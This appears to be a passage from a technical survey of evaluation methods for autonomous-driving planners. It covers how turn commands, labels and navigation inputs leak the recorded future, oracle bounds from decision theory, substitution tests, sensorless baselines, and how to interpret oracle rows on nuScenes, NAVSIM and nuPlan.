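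HUGSIM supplies a turn command but no route, so Gao and colleagues took garage's target points from the recorded path. These points show the human driver's exact position across the road, for example if the driver swung out around a parked van. They do not show the driver's speed, because they lie at fixed distances. Moving the points to the centre of the lane would remove the information about position and keep the directions.

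### Turn commands

A command such as "left" or "straight" seems too short to reveal much, but this depends on how the code chooses it.

Gao and colleagues report that the command given to UniAD, a widely used planner trained on nuScenes, depends only on whether the last point of the recorded future lies 2 m to one side. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes dataset, gives the length of that future as three seconds. The command is therefore "right" if the driver ended up at least 2 m to the right after three seconds, "left" if at least 2 m to the left, and "straight" otherwise.

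NAVSIM also uses a 2 m threshold, but applies it to the map. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues) explains that the code finds the lane centreline along the route, takes the point 20 m ahead of the ego, and checks how far that point lies to the side. If no route is available, the command is "unknown".

The difference matters on a bend. Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier example is standing beside a road that curves to the right with a 150 m radius, and the ego is driving at 10 m/s. After d metres along the curve, the ego has moved about d²/300 m to the right. If the pedestrian waits, the driver covers 30 m in three seconds and ends up 3 m to the right. If she steps out, the driver stops after 15 m, only 0.75 m to the right. The centreline point 20 m ahead is 1.3 m to the right in either case.

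| Source of the command | She waits, driver continues | She steps out, driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded position after 3 s (nuScenes) | Right | Straight |
| Centreline 20 m ahead (NAVSIM) | Straight | Straight |
| Junction decisions only (*GridDriver*) | Follow the road | Follow the road |

A planner that can see the bend and receives the command "straight" can infer that the driver slowed down. The command also reveals the driver's behaviour at junctions. While a driver waits for a gap before turning left, the nuScenes rule gives "straight", and it switches to "left" only when the driver is about to go. The planner can then infer from the command when the gap is large enough, and judging this is the hardest part of the manoeuvre.

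In *GridDriver* (last row of the table), the navigation text describes decisions at junctions and ignores road curvature, to reveal less about the shape of the future trajectory. The text still comes from the driven trajectories, so its timing needs checking. If the code looks a fixed number of seconds ahead for the next junction, a driver who waits and a driver who turns will get different instructions.

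NAVSIM's rule can produce a command that omits a turn the plan needs to include. At 10 m/s, a four-second plan covers 40 m, so the turn may begin after the 20 m point. Looking further along the route would solve this without using the recording, and richer navigation inputs, such as a full route, avoid the problem entirely.

A planner trained with a command that leaks the future tends to receive the same kind of command on new benchmarks. On KITScenes, three planners, including UniAD, received commands derived from the true next three seconds, because their nuScenes training used that window. This is reasonable if the aim is to run each model as its developers intended, but it again gives these planners information about the drive they are scored on.

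A planner may also ignore its command. When Gao and colleagues switched the command from left to right at T-junctions, UniAD's plan changed direction by about 80 degrees, while the plan of WA-JEPA, a planner trained on NAVSIM, changed by less than one degree. In WA-JEPA's training data, 78% of turns were already visible in the car's past motion, so it had little need for the command. A command that leaks the future would probably help UniAD a lot but a planner like WA-JEPA only a little. The audit only identifies inputs that could leak, so an experiment is needed to find out which ones affect the score.

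### Other road users' futures

The later movements of other road users can reveal why the ego went where it did, even though they do not directly show where it went. A planner that knows the car ahead is about to brake can brake early without any forecast. These inputs are usually easy to find, because the planner receives positions for times after the decision, as in DiffStack's open-loop tests.

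Labels for the present can also contain information about the future. nuPlan's near-perfect object tracks come from an offline system that uses both past and future detections and, as Karnchanachari and colleagues note, is not constrained by latency or causality. A car's estimated speed may therefore start to fall slightly before the car brakes. The effect on a plan is probably small, but it would be largest just before a sudden manoeuvre, when an early warning is most useful. A comparison with tracks built only from past detections would show how large the effect is.

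nuPlan's traffic lights need a similar check. Its labelling system infers their colour from how road users move and does not use camera images. If road users are moving through the junction in the direction a light controls, the label is green. If they are slowing down or standing in the lane that approaches the junction, the label is red. A real car can see the colour of a light, so the information itself is admissible. The label would leak, however, if the system counted the ego as one of the road users or used movements after the moment of decision. A red light might then mean only that the ego's driver was about to stop.

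There is some evidence that the ego's motion alone does not determine the traffic-light labels. When Dauner and colleagues tried to add a traffic-light rule to NAVSIM, which builds on nuPlan's data, the human driver often appeared to run red lights. They attributed these cases to label errors and left the rule out. Such cases should be rare if the labelled colour were determined by the ego's own motion.

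### Navigation that does not match training

Navigation input can distort a test even when it is admissible. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues audited the navigation input that Bench2Drive gives planners. Its routes are set before the drive begins, and the test has no recorded driver whose future could leak. However, planners received different navigation input in the test than in training.

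Each route starts as a few widely spaced points, which the software fills in to make a line with a point roughly every metre. Every point has a command attached, such as "turn left". At each step, the software picks one point and gives the planner its position, its command or both. Picking the wrong point therefore affects the command as well.

In the training data, this target point was a median of 4.94 m ahead of the ego, with 90% of the distances between 4.06 and 6.60 m, and it moved forward smoothly. The test software instead used a thinned-out version of the route and picked the next point more than 4 m away. Because few points remained, the target was roughly ten times as far away as in training and jumped forward by tens of metres. As a result, a command could arrive too early. In one of the audit's illustrations, the ego receives "turn right" before the junction and starts to turn,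 then receives "straight" at the junction.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced the test software's route planner with one that follows the full line and picks the first point at least 4.06 m ahead. They took this distance from the training data and did not tune it on driving scores.

They found a second fault, in the controller that turns plans into steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's trajectory and another that points at the target point. It uses the second angle and ignores the plan whenever the second angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames.

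The audit tested both corrections on UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end planner, using ten development routes. It also included a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at 5 m/s and steers toward the target point.

| Planner | Set-up | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Original | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD | Original | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD | Planner's own steering | 19.76 | 0% |
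| UniAD | Own steering and aligned target points | 26.06 | 10% |
| VAD | Original | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD | Planner's own steering | 52.49 | 30% |
| VAD | Own steering and aligned target points | 59.32 | 30% |

Aligning the target points raised the driving score by 6.3 points for UniAD and 6.8 for VAD. UniAD's success rate rose by only one route out of ten, and VAD's did not change. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues applied the alignment only after correcting the steering, so the results do not show its effect under the original controller. The steering correction had a much larger effect on UniAD. Most of UniAD's original score came from the controller steering toward the route, which also explains why a baseline without sensors came within five points of that score.

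The alignment was also incomplete. The share of frames with a target behind the car fell from 13.7% to 0.9% for UniAD but rose from 0.6% to 12.7% for VAD. In those frames, VAD had left its intended path, and the route ran back behind it.

This mismatch differs from a leak because a real car could have received either version of the target points. The unfamiliar version made the planners look worse than they were, whereas a leak usually makes a planner look better. Making the test inputs resemble the training inputs is enough to correct the mismatch, but doing the same with a leaking command would preserve the leak, as on KITScenes. Replacing the command only at test time would create a mismatch like Bench2Drive's, and the score could fall simply because the input is unfamiliar. A fair test of UniAD with a route-based command therefore requires training it with that command first.

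## Measuring how much the future adds to a score

Measuring how much a leaking input adds to a score requires comparing the planner's scores with and without it. A short result from decision theory shows whether the input should raise or lower the score, and explains why published oracles sometimes show the opposite.

### Why an oracle should not do worse

Let Z be everything a planner knows at the moment of decision, Y the future, and C(a, Y) the cost of driving trajectory a if Y happens. E stands for an average over scenes. A realisable planner has to choose a from Z alone, so the best it can do is pick the trajectory with the lowest expected cost given Z. An oracle sees Y first and picks the best trajectory for it. Their average costs are

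$$V_{real} = E\big[\min_a E[C(a,Y)\mid Z]\big], \qquad V_{oracle} = E\big[\min_a C(a,Y)\big].$$

The oracle's cost is never higher. Take any trajectory that a realisable planner might choose. Whatever the future turns out to be, the oracle could have chosen the same trajectory, so its cost is at most as high. If that holds in every scene, it also holds on average, and therefore

$$V_{oracle} \le V_{real}.$$

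In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the difference between the best expected score with knowledge of the future and the best expected score without it. It is zero if knowing the future would never improve the plan.

The proof holds only if both planners minimise the same cost over the same candidate trajectories, both find the true minimum, and both are graded by that cost. Driving experiments often break one of these conditions. In DiffStack, for example, changing the goal can also change the candidates. A neural network that receives the true endpoint doesn't minimise anything exactly and may use the endpoint badly. A planner that aims for the human's endpoint may lose points on a benchmark that scores progress and safety margins. In any of these cases, an "oracle" can lose to an ordinary planner.

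The future must also be the same whatever the ego does, as it is in replayed traffic. With reactive traffic, an oracle would need other drivers' responses to each candidate, which the recording does not contain.

Even when all the conditions hold, the gap between a real planner and an oracle has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (V_{planner} - V_{real}) + (V_{real} - V_{oracle}).$$

Better engineering can shrink the first part, but the second would remain even for a perfect planner, because no planner can know the future. An oracle's score alone does not show how large each part is.

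### What the endpoint is worth at the crosswalk

In the pedestrian example, the human driver ends up at 15 m if the pedestrian steps out and at 30 m if she waits. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely, the planner cannot predict which will happen, and the only cost is DiffStack's goal term, which is half the squared distance from the recorded endpoint.

| Plan | Cost if she steps out | Cost if she waits | Average |
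|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 15 m | 0 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Continue to 30 m | 112.5 | 0 | 56.25 |
| End at 22.5 m | 28.125 | 28.125 | 28.125 |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner can only stop or continue, perfect information about the pedestrian is worth 56.25. If it can choose any endpoint, the best choice without that information is the midpoint, and perfect information is worth half as much, 28.125.

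The midpoint is also a bad plan. The crosswalk is 20 m ahead, so a plan that ends at 22.5 m puts the car on it whether or not the pedestrian steps out. Squared distance from the recording rewards this compromise, and a collision term would rule it out. The value of information always depends on the scoring function, so we can learn little about driving from a small value under a bad one.

The value of the recorded endpoint also depends on what the planner can already work out. Suppose a better planner reads the pedestrian's posture and is right 90% of the time. If it chooses between stopping and continuing, its average cost is 11.25 (a tenth of 112.5). The recorded endpoint is therefore worth 11.25 to this planner, compared with 56.25 to one that cannot read her at all.

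### Charging the oracle for foresight

An oracle cost of zero is a correct lower bound, but no real planner could get anywhere near it. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, describe a way to get a more useful one. They let the decision-maker see the future but add a penalty for using it. For a cost-minimising planner, the simplest version is a charge m(a, Y) that averages zero for any trajectory chosen from Z alone. Then

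$$E\big[\min_a \{C(a,Y) + m(a,Y)\}\big] \le V_{real}.$$

The earlier proof still works. A realisable planner pays nothing on average, and the oracle could still copy its choice.

At the crosswalk, with only the two plans available, let the charge be 45 when the plan matches what the pedestrian does and −45 when it doesn't. For a planner that can't predict her, each case happens half the time, so the charge averages zero. The oracle's total is now 45 for the matching plan and 112.5 − 45 = 67.5 for the other, so it takes the matching plan and the lower bound rises from 0 to 45. A charge of 56.25 brings both totals to 56.25, which is exactly the best that a realisable planner can do. With a charge of 70, the oracle would choose the wrong plan, whose total is 42.5, so the bound would be looser again but still valid.

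For a single decision like this one, the ideal charge is the expected cost of a trajectory given Z minus its actual cost. Adding this charge to the actual cost gives the expected cost, so the oracle's knowledge no longer helps. With a sequence of decisions, the ideal charge depends on the optimal expected cost from each later point onward. A bound is only needed when that optimal cost is unknown, so in practice people approximate it.

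Even a rough approximation of the value of knowing the future can make an oracle baseline much more accurate. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown and Smith, 2022), a tutorial with the same main title as the earlier paper, gives the example of a shop that orders stock over five periods without knowing demand. The problem is small enough to solve exactly. When demand is highly variable, the optimal policy costs 607.14. An oracle that knows all demand in advance has a cost of 248.00, which is a lower bound on the optimal cost but only 41% of it. Brown and Smith then add a penalty that cancels only the amount by which knowing a period's demand lowers that same period's costs, and the bound rises to 599.85, or 99%. When demand is less variable, the oracle without a penalty still has a cost of 248.00, but this is 84% of the optimal cost of 293.94, so the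 oracle is more misleading when demand is harder to predict.

A tight bound also shows when to stop looking for a better policy. In one of the harder inventory problems in the 2010 paper, a simple ordering rule cost $111 and the bound was $92, so a much better rule might have existed. Brown and colleagues noticed that the rule ordered too much when demand was about to fall. After they corrected the estimate of future costs used in both the rule and the penalty, the rule's cost fell to $107.5 and the bound rose to $107.0.

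The method also works if the oracle sees only part of the future. In another version of Brown and Smith's stock problem, prices and average demand shift over time. Knowing everything reduces the cost to 46.5% of the optimum, but knowing only the shifts, and not the actual demand in each period, reduces it only to 98.6%, so almost all the value of foresight came from knowing the individual demands. A comparable driving experiment would reveal the other cars' futures but hide the ego's endpoint, and then do the reverse.

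Applying the charge to driving is harder because the charge needs an average over all possible futures, and a recording contains only one future per scene. The average must therefore come from a forecasting model. Brown and colleagues show that random errors in the estimated charge weaken the bound but leave it valid if they average to zero. A biased forecast can make the bound invalid. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 80% of the time, but the model's forecast is 50%. A planner that always stops then has an average cost of 22.5, while the charge of 45 still gives a supposed lower bound of 45.

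### The substitution test

A simpler experiment needs no model of possible futures. It keeps the planner, its weights and the scenes fixed, changes only the goal, and measures how the score changes. The table shows five kinds of goal and where each would lie in the pedestrian example if she steps out.

| Goal | Position | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | 15 m | The score with full knowledge of the endpoint |
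| True endpoint plus noise | 15 m, with a typical error of 1, 2, 4 or 8 m | How precise that knowledge has to be |
| Predicted endpoint | 22.5 m for a network that predicts the average of two equally likely outcomes | How well current inputs can replace it |
| Route with speed limit | 42 m at 50 km/h | The score with map and route information only |
| Constant velocity | 30 m | The score with no information beyond the ego's current motion |

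The noisy runs are useful because a little noise does not remove a leak. The two possible endpoints are 15 m apart. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the planner picks the endpoint nearer to its noisy goal. With a standard deviation of 2 m, it picks the wrong one about once in 11,000 scenes. At 4 m it is wrong 3% of the time, and at 8 m, 17%. If a score barely changes with 2 m of noise, the planner may still be inferring from the goal that the driver stopped.

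The candidates, scenes and grading also have to stay the same, so none of them can depend on the goal being tested. DiffStack's hindsight cost would penalise a planner for missing a position it was not given. Collisions, progress and road departures would be better measures, with the hindsight cost reported alongside them.

If engineers tuned or trained the planner with the true endpoint, keeping its weights fixed can make a replacement goal look worse than it is. The test is worth running twice, once with the weights frozen and once after retuning or retraining for each goal. The frozen run measures how much the existing planner relies on the future, while the second run comes closer to measuring how much that information adds to the score, because the planner has been adjusted to work without it.

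The comparison should be made scene by scene, by subtracting the score under the replacement goal from the score under the true endpoint and then averaging the differences. This removes most of the variation between easy and hard scenes, but it requires scores for individual scenes, not just a benchmark's published averages. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that one cannot even recover the average PDMS, NAVSIM's overall score, from the averages of its components.

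The confidence interval for the average difference should treat each driving log as one unit, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same situation. One way is to draw logs at random with replacement, recompute the average difference, repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 frames from only 136 longer scenarios, or about 88 frames per scenario. If the correlation between frames from the same scenario were just 0.1, the correct interval would be about three times as wide as one that treated every frame as independent.

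*NavVerse* (2026) ran such a test in robotics, although the hidden information concerned the present. The navigation system it tested had to find objects in simulated buildings and streets. The system succeeded in 6.42% of episodes without help, 27.83% when given the object's true location, and 100% when given the full reference path. The last result shows that the robot could follow a correct route, so its failures came from finding the object and planning a way to it.

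### How the ranking of two planners can reverse

Even if every planner receives the same privileged input, their ranking may depend on it. The following scores are invented, with higher being better.

| Goal | Planner A | Planner B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| Route with speed limit | 74 | 80 | −6 |
| Loss | 16 | 6 | |

Planner A might follow its goal closely but forecast poorly, while planner B relies more on its own forecasts. The recorded endpoint makes up for A's weakness, as it did for the planner that could not predict the pedestrian's movement. A real car would not have that endpoint, so only the second row applies to it, and B would be the better choice.

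A paper that reported only the first row would get this wrong, even with thousands of scenes, because more scenes narrow the interval around A's lead of 4 but don't remove the effect of the leak. The relevant figure is the change in A's lead between goals, which is 10 points here, with its own interval by log. If that interval includes zero, the test has not shown that the leak favours one planner over the other.

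### GoalFlow with and without the true endpoint

*GoalFlow* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these conditions on NAVSIM. Its end-to-end planner uses cameras and lidar, and chooses a goal before generating a trajectory.

The possible goals come from a fixed vocabulary. Xing and colleagues took the endpoints of human trajectories in the training data, each with a position and a heading, and grouped them into clusters, typically 4,096 or 8,192. The centre of each cluster is one candidate goal. This gives a dense set of places where a car might be in four seconds, without a detailed lane map.

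A neural network then gives every candidate two scores based on the current scene. The first estimates how close the candidate is to where the human driver will end up. Its training target falls exponentially with distance from the true endpoint, so a candidate 1 m further away gets about 37% as much weight. The second estimates whether a car placed at the candidate would have all four corners inside the drivable area. GoalFlow takes a weighted sum of the two scores' logarithms and picks the candidate with the highest total.

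Next, a generative model produces 128 or 256 trajectories guided by the chosen goal. GoalFlow selects one by trading off distance to the goal against progress. It also generates a trajectory without the goal. If this differs a lot from the selected trajectory, GoalFlow treats the goal as unreliable and follows the trajectory generated without it.

During training, GoalFlow uses the human driver's endpoint as both a label and an input, but in the normal test it predicts the goal. The results table has one extra row, marked with a dagger, that reports the score when the true endpoint replaces the predicted goal.

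| Planner | No at-fault collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| GoalFlow, predicted goal | 98.4 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| GoalFlow, true endpoint | 99.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Recorded human trajectory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

GoalFlow achieved its published score of 90.3 without information about the future. Giving it the human driver's true endpoint adds 1.8 points, much less than its 6.3-point lead over TransFuser, an earlier planner that also uses cameras and lidar. Most of the gain comes from avoiding collisions and near-collisions, while progress hardly changes. This is consistent with the endpoint containing information about what other road users did, because the human driver had already responded to them.

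Some of the 1.8-point difference may not come from knowing the future. GoalFlow's training used exact endpoints as goals, so the true endpoint is more like its training inputs than a cluster centre is, and it is also more precise. Adding the noise condition would help separate precision from knowledge of the future, since a small error in the true endpoint would remove the first but keep most of the second. The results table also has no intervals, which matters for a difference of this size.

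Xing and colleagues describe 92.1 as very close to the human's 94.8 and take this as evidence that goals guide the planner well. That is a reasonable reading, but the remaining gap of 2.7 points is larger than the gain from giving GoalFlow the human's endpoint. The endpoint did not make up for the planner's other errors. The drivable-area score fell slightly, from 98.3 to 97.9, perhaps because the usual scorer avoids goals near the road's edge and the human sometimes ended up there.

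*TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a score of 95.5 for a planner that works from sensor data, above both GoalFlow's 92.1 with the true endpoint and the score of the human trajectories. This does not contradict the oracle inequality, because GoalFlow does not search for the trajectory with the highest PDMS, and the true endpoint gives it only one fact about the future.

Comparing different planners is a much less reliable way to measure the value of privileged information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested planners that receive the true positions of surrounding objects on NAVSIM. The best two, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, scored 87.88 and 87.51, against 84.00 for the strongest camera- or lidar-based planner in the comparison. The paper calls this advantage "moderate rather than decisive". But both planners would trail GoalFlow, which scored 90.3, and would be far behind a score of 95.5, so the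 size and even the sign of the advantage depend on which sensor-based planner is chosen. Running PLUTO once with true objects and once with detected ones would isolate the effect of the information. Karnchanachari and colleagues isolated it on nuPlan by adding noise to the object tracks.

### Planners that cannot see

Researchers can also take information away from a planner. A blind baseline receives no camera images, lidar or tracked objects, so it has a smaller Z in the terms used above. If it scores about as well as planners with sensors, then perception adds little to the score under that test's cost, and the test cannot show which planner perceives the road best.

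Zhai, Feng and colleagues built such a planner, AD-MLP, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). It is a very small neural network that takes 21 numbers as input. Twelve give the ego's position and heading in the past four frames, six give its current velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. It outputs the ego's path for the next three seconds.

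On nuScenes, the average displacement error was 0.29 m for AD-MLP, 0.37 m for VAD, which uses cameras, and 1.03 m for UniAD. AD-MLP collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this difference comes from only two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check also used a coarse 0.5 m grid, on which about 2% of the recorded human trajectories overlapped with an obstacle, although the human drivers had not hit anything.

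Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs one at a time. The error was 0.97 m with past positions alone, 0.49 m after adding acceleration, 0.35 m after adding velocity, and 0.29 m after adding the command. The last step is a small test of leakage, because the command is derived from the human driver's position three seconds later. Adding it removed 17% of the remaining error. Some of that reduction is the legitimate benefit of knowing which way to turn. Testing with a command taken from the map would show how much.

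The past trajectory is a more debatable input. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, fixed an open issue in AD-MLP and removed this input to prevent a possible leak of the label. They argue that a human driver, not the planner under test, produced the trajectory. They also write that no existing method uses it, but Zhai and colleagues list it among VAD's inputs.

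The corrected baseline, Ego-MLP, receives only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the driving command. Li and colleagues compared it with UniAD and VAD, each with and without the ego vehicle's motion as an input to the planner and the perception stage. They recalculated all the scores with the same code and a finer 0.1 m grid, so the collision rates cannot be compared with those of Zhai and colleagues. They also added a measure of how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

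| Planner | Ego motion as input | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank images | Yes | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

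Ego-MLP matches or beats both camera-based planners on displacement error and is about level with them on collisions, so AD-MLP's result did not depend on the past trajectory. *TAD-E2E* (2025) also found that a network with only the vehicle's state does well on nuScenes. Ego-MLP removes the past trajectory as a possible leak, but it still receives the driving command, which is a better-documented one.

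The last row comes from a substitution test on the cameras. With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its average error rose by only 9 cm. When Li and colleagues instead halved the speed reported to VAD and left the images alone, the error rose from 0.37 to 3.19 m. VAD can learn to use its cameras, since blank images raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 m in the version without ego motion. It relies on them little when its speed is an input, because about 74% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

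Perception matters more in the other scenes. When Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to their simple camera-based planner, its collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% when the command was to go straight, but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns. Only 13% of the test samples are turns, so the overall average got worse and hid the benefit. The road-edge measure also separates the planners better, with Ego-MLP leaving the road nearly twice as often as UniAD. However, a planner can score well on this measure by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and got a lower crossing rate than any planner in the table.

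A blind planner falls far behind the best planners on NAVSIM, though one was level with them on nuScenes. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that NAVSIM selects scenes in which the car's past motion is not enough to work out its future plan. In Xing and colleagues' results, driving on at constant velocity scores 20.6 and a small blind network, given only the ego's state, scores 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser and 90.3 for GoalFlow. GoalFlow's 24.7-point lead over the blind network reflects both its sensors and a better design, but it is far larger than the 1.8 points that GoalFlow gained from the true endpoint.

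## Reading oracle rows in a results table

Many results tables include a reference row next to the ordinary planners. The row may show the recorded human drive, a planner given perfect predictions or perfect object positions, or whichever of many candidate trajectories has the best true score. Papers often treat this row as an upper bound, which is sometimes wrong.

To tell whether the oracle inequality from the previous section applies to a row, a reader needs to know what information the planner received, what it optimised, and which score was used to evaluate it.

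### Expert replay on Val14

Expert replay outputs the recorded human trajectory as its plan, so it uses the ego's whole logged future but optimises nothing. Dauner and colleagues included it in their results on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with up to 100 from each of 14 types.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |
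| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

In open loop, expert replay scores 100 because the test measures distance from the recorded trajectory. PDM-Closed follows the lane centre at speeds set by its own rules, so it often ends up away from the recorded position. nuPlan gives a scenario zero if more than 30% of the plans miss that position by too much, for example by more than 16 m after eight seconds.

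A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how well it drives. PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a small neural network to correct the rest. nuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drives the same way, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

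With replayed traffic, the human drive scores about six points below 100, even though every other car moves as it did on the day. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to nuPlan's controller, which sometimes drifts away from the trajectory it should follow. The human drivers also broke some rules. They report sub-scores of 97 for speed limits, 98 for staying on the drivable area and 94 for time to collision, which checks whether the ego vehicle would hit something within about a second if everyone kept their speed. Based on the published weights, the averaged sub-scores account for roughly three points of the shortfall, and the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic account for about three more.

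PDM-Closed reaches nearly the same total but loses points for different reasons. PDM-Hybrid, which drives the same way, scores 100 for speed limits and for staying on the drivable area, but only 92 for progress, compared with 99 for the human. nuPlan measures progress relative to the human driver, who often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys the limit loses points. PDM-Closed also simulates how the controller will carry out each candidate before choosing one, which reduces the drift. So its score of 93 is weak evidence that it drives about as well as a human.

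With reactive traffic, other cars may no longer move as they did in the recording. Suppose the human drove at 10 m/s, 15 m behind a car going the same speed, but in the simulation that car slows to 8 m/s. Expert replay keeps to its recorded positions and hits the car after 7.5 seconds. nuPlan counts the collision as the ego's fault, so the scenario scores zero. PDM-Closed slows down as the gap shrinks. Dauner and colleagues give no sub-scores for expert replay in reactive traffic, but collisions of this kind are the most likely reason its score drops from 94 to 80.

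PDM-Closed's 92 also depends on the traffic model. In the learned traffic of *nuPlan-R*, the scores of the rule-based planners fell.

The choice of scenarios also matters. *PlanAgent* (2024) reports results on Test14-hard, a more difficult set of nuPlan scenarios. On this set, expert replay scores about 21 points higher than PDM-Closed with replayed traffic (85.96 against 65.07) but about 6 points lower with reactive traffic (68.80 against 75.18).

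Expert replay involves no training, so its score should be the same in every paper that uses the same scenarios and simulator, which makes the row a useful check. *Plan-R1* (2025) gives expert replay 93.53 and 80.32 on Val14, which agrees with Dauner and colleagues. The caption of the *PlanAgent* table names Val14 and Test14-hard, but the first pair of expert scores, 94.03 and 75.86, matches what *Plan-R1* lists for a third set, Test14-random. Either a label is wrong or the set-ups differ, and a reader should find out which before comparing planners across the two papers.

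A planner can also outscore the human driver on NAVSIM. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.6 for its best planner, against 94.8 for the human. Rao and colleagues also bent and stretched recorded trajectories from the training data and scored the results. Among scenes with at least one variant that passed their quality checks, 55% had a variant that beat the human. When the human scored below 95, the weighted loss almost always came from progress alone. A human can drive cautiously, do nothing wrong, and still fall short of NAVSIM's estimate of possible progress, which *DriveFuture* (2026) calls a "safe upper-bound".

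### When more information lowers the score

Reference rows with extra information raise a related problem that also occurs with ordinary inputs. Dauner and colleagues trained four versions of PDM-Open, the small network that receives no information about other road users.

| Inputs to PDM-Open | Open loop | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current motion | 69 | 50 | 51 |
| Current and past motion | 72 | 34 | 38 |
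| Current motion and route centreline | 85 | 53 | 54 |
| Current and past motion, route centreline | 86 | 50 | 54 |

Adding the centreline to the current motion raises the open-loop score by 16 points but the reactive score by only 3. The road's direction helps a lot in predicting where the human driver went over eight seconds, but it doesn't help a planner brake for a car missing from its input.

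Adding past motion alone raises the open-loop score by 3 points and lowers the reactive score by 13. A likely reason is that recorded past motion comes from a competent human, while in closed loop it includes the network's own mistakes, which the network then continues.

The same may be true of privileged inputs, so the recorded endpoint could help a planner a lot in open loop but not at all in closed loop.

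### Perfect predictions and perfect perception

Some tables include a planner that receives the true future movements of other road users instead of forecasts, as in the best row of DiffStack's results. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tests each of five planners with its usual forecasts, with the true futures of the ten nearest road users, and with no forecasts. The scores below are for Val14 with replayed traffic.

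| Planner | Usual forecasts | True futures | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 93.80 | 41.07 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.83 | 81.04 | 58.14 |
| DIPP | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 |
| DTPP | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 |
| GameFormer | 34.99 | 33.92 | 30.24 |

GameFormer is a network that predicts the movements of all road users together, including the ego vehicle. DIPP takes a network's first plan for the ego vehicle and improves it by minimising a cost. Using true futures raises the scores of both DIPP versions and PDM-Closed by about one point. PDM-Closed's crude constant-velocity forecast is therefore nearly as useful as the true futures in these scenarios.

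DTPP loses 11 points when it receives the true futures. It picks plans with a learned cost function, which may work well only with forecasts like those from its own predictor, but Distelzweig and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They also ran DTPP on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios with jaywalkers, parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic. True futures improved its sub-scores for collisions and time to collision, but larger losses on other parts of the score lowered its total from 37.27 to 25.12.

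In reactive traffic, a recording doesn't contain the other cars' responses to the planner, so Distelzweig and colleagues generated the "true" futures with IDM. This works for planners that can use a different forecast for each candidate. PDM-Closed uses one forecast for all its candidates, and no single forecast can be right for all of them, so its cell in the table is marked "N/A".

Even with no prediction error, the score depends on the planner. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), two planners with perfect predictions reached closed-loop scores of 0.746 and 0.881 in the same interactive scenarios. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes its oracle more carefully, as showing the upper bound of the influence of prediction accuracy. Errors remained with the oracle, and the paper's own learned predictor did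 about as well.

PDM-Closed needed better candidate trajectories on interPlan. When Distelzweig and colleagues added candidates that can change lanes, for a total of 60, its score rose from 41.88 to 63.66. With 60 candidates of the original type, it scored only 42.96. Readers cannot detect this kind of weakness from a row with perfect predictions, because the planner still chooses from the same candidates.

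The row without predictions needs as much scrutiny as the oracle row, because papers can remove predictions in different ways and give the rows nearly the same name. When Dauner and colleagues removed forecasting from PDM-Closed, its score on Val14 with reactive traffic fell by 6 points, from 92 to 86. In the experiment by Distelzweig and colleagues, it fell by 52 points, to 40. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced all future positions with zeros, whereas Dauner and colleagues may have treated the other road users as stationary.

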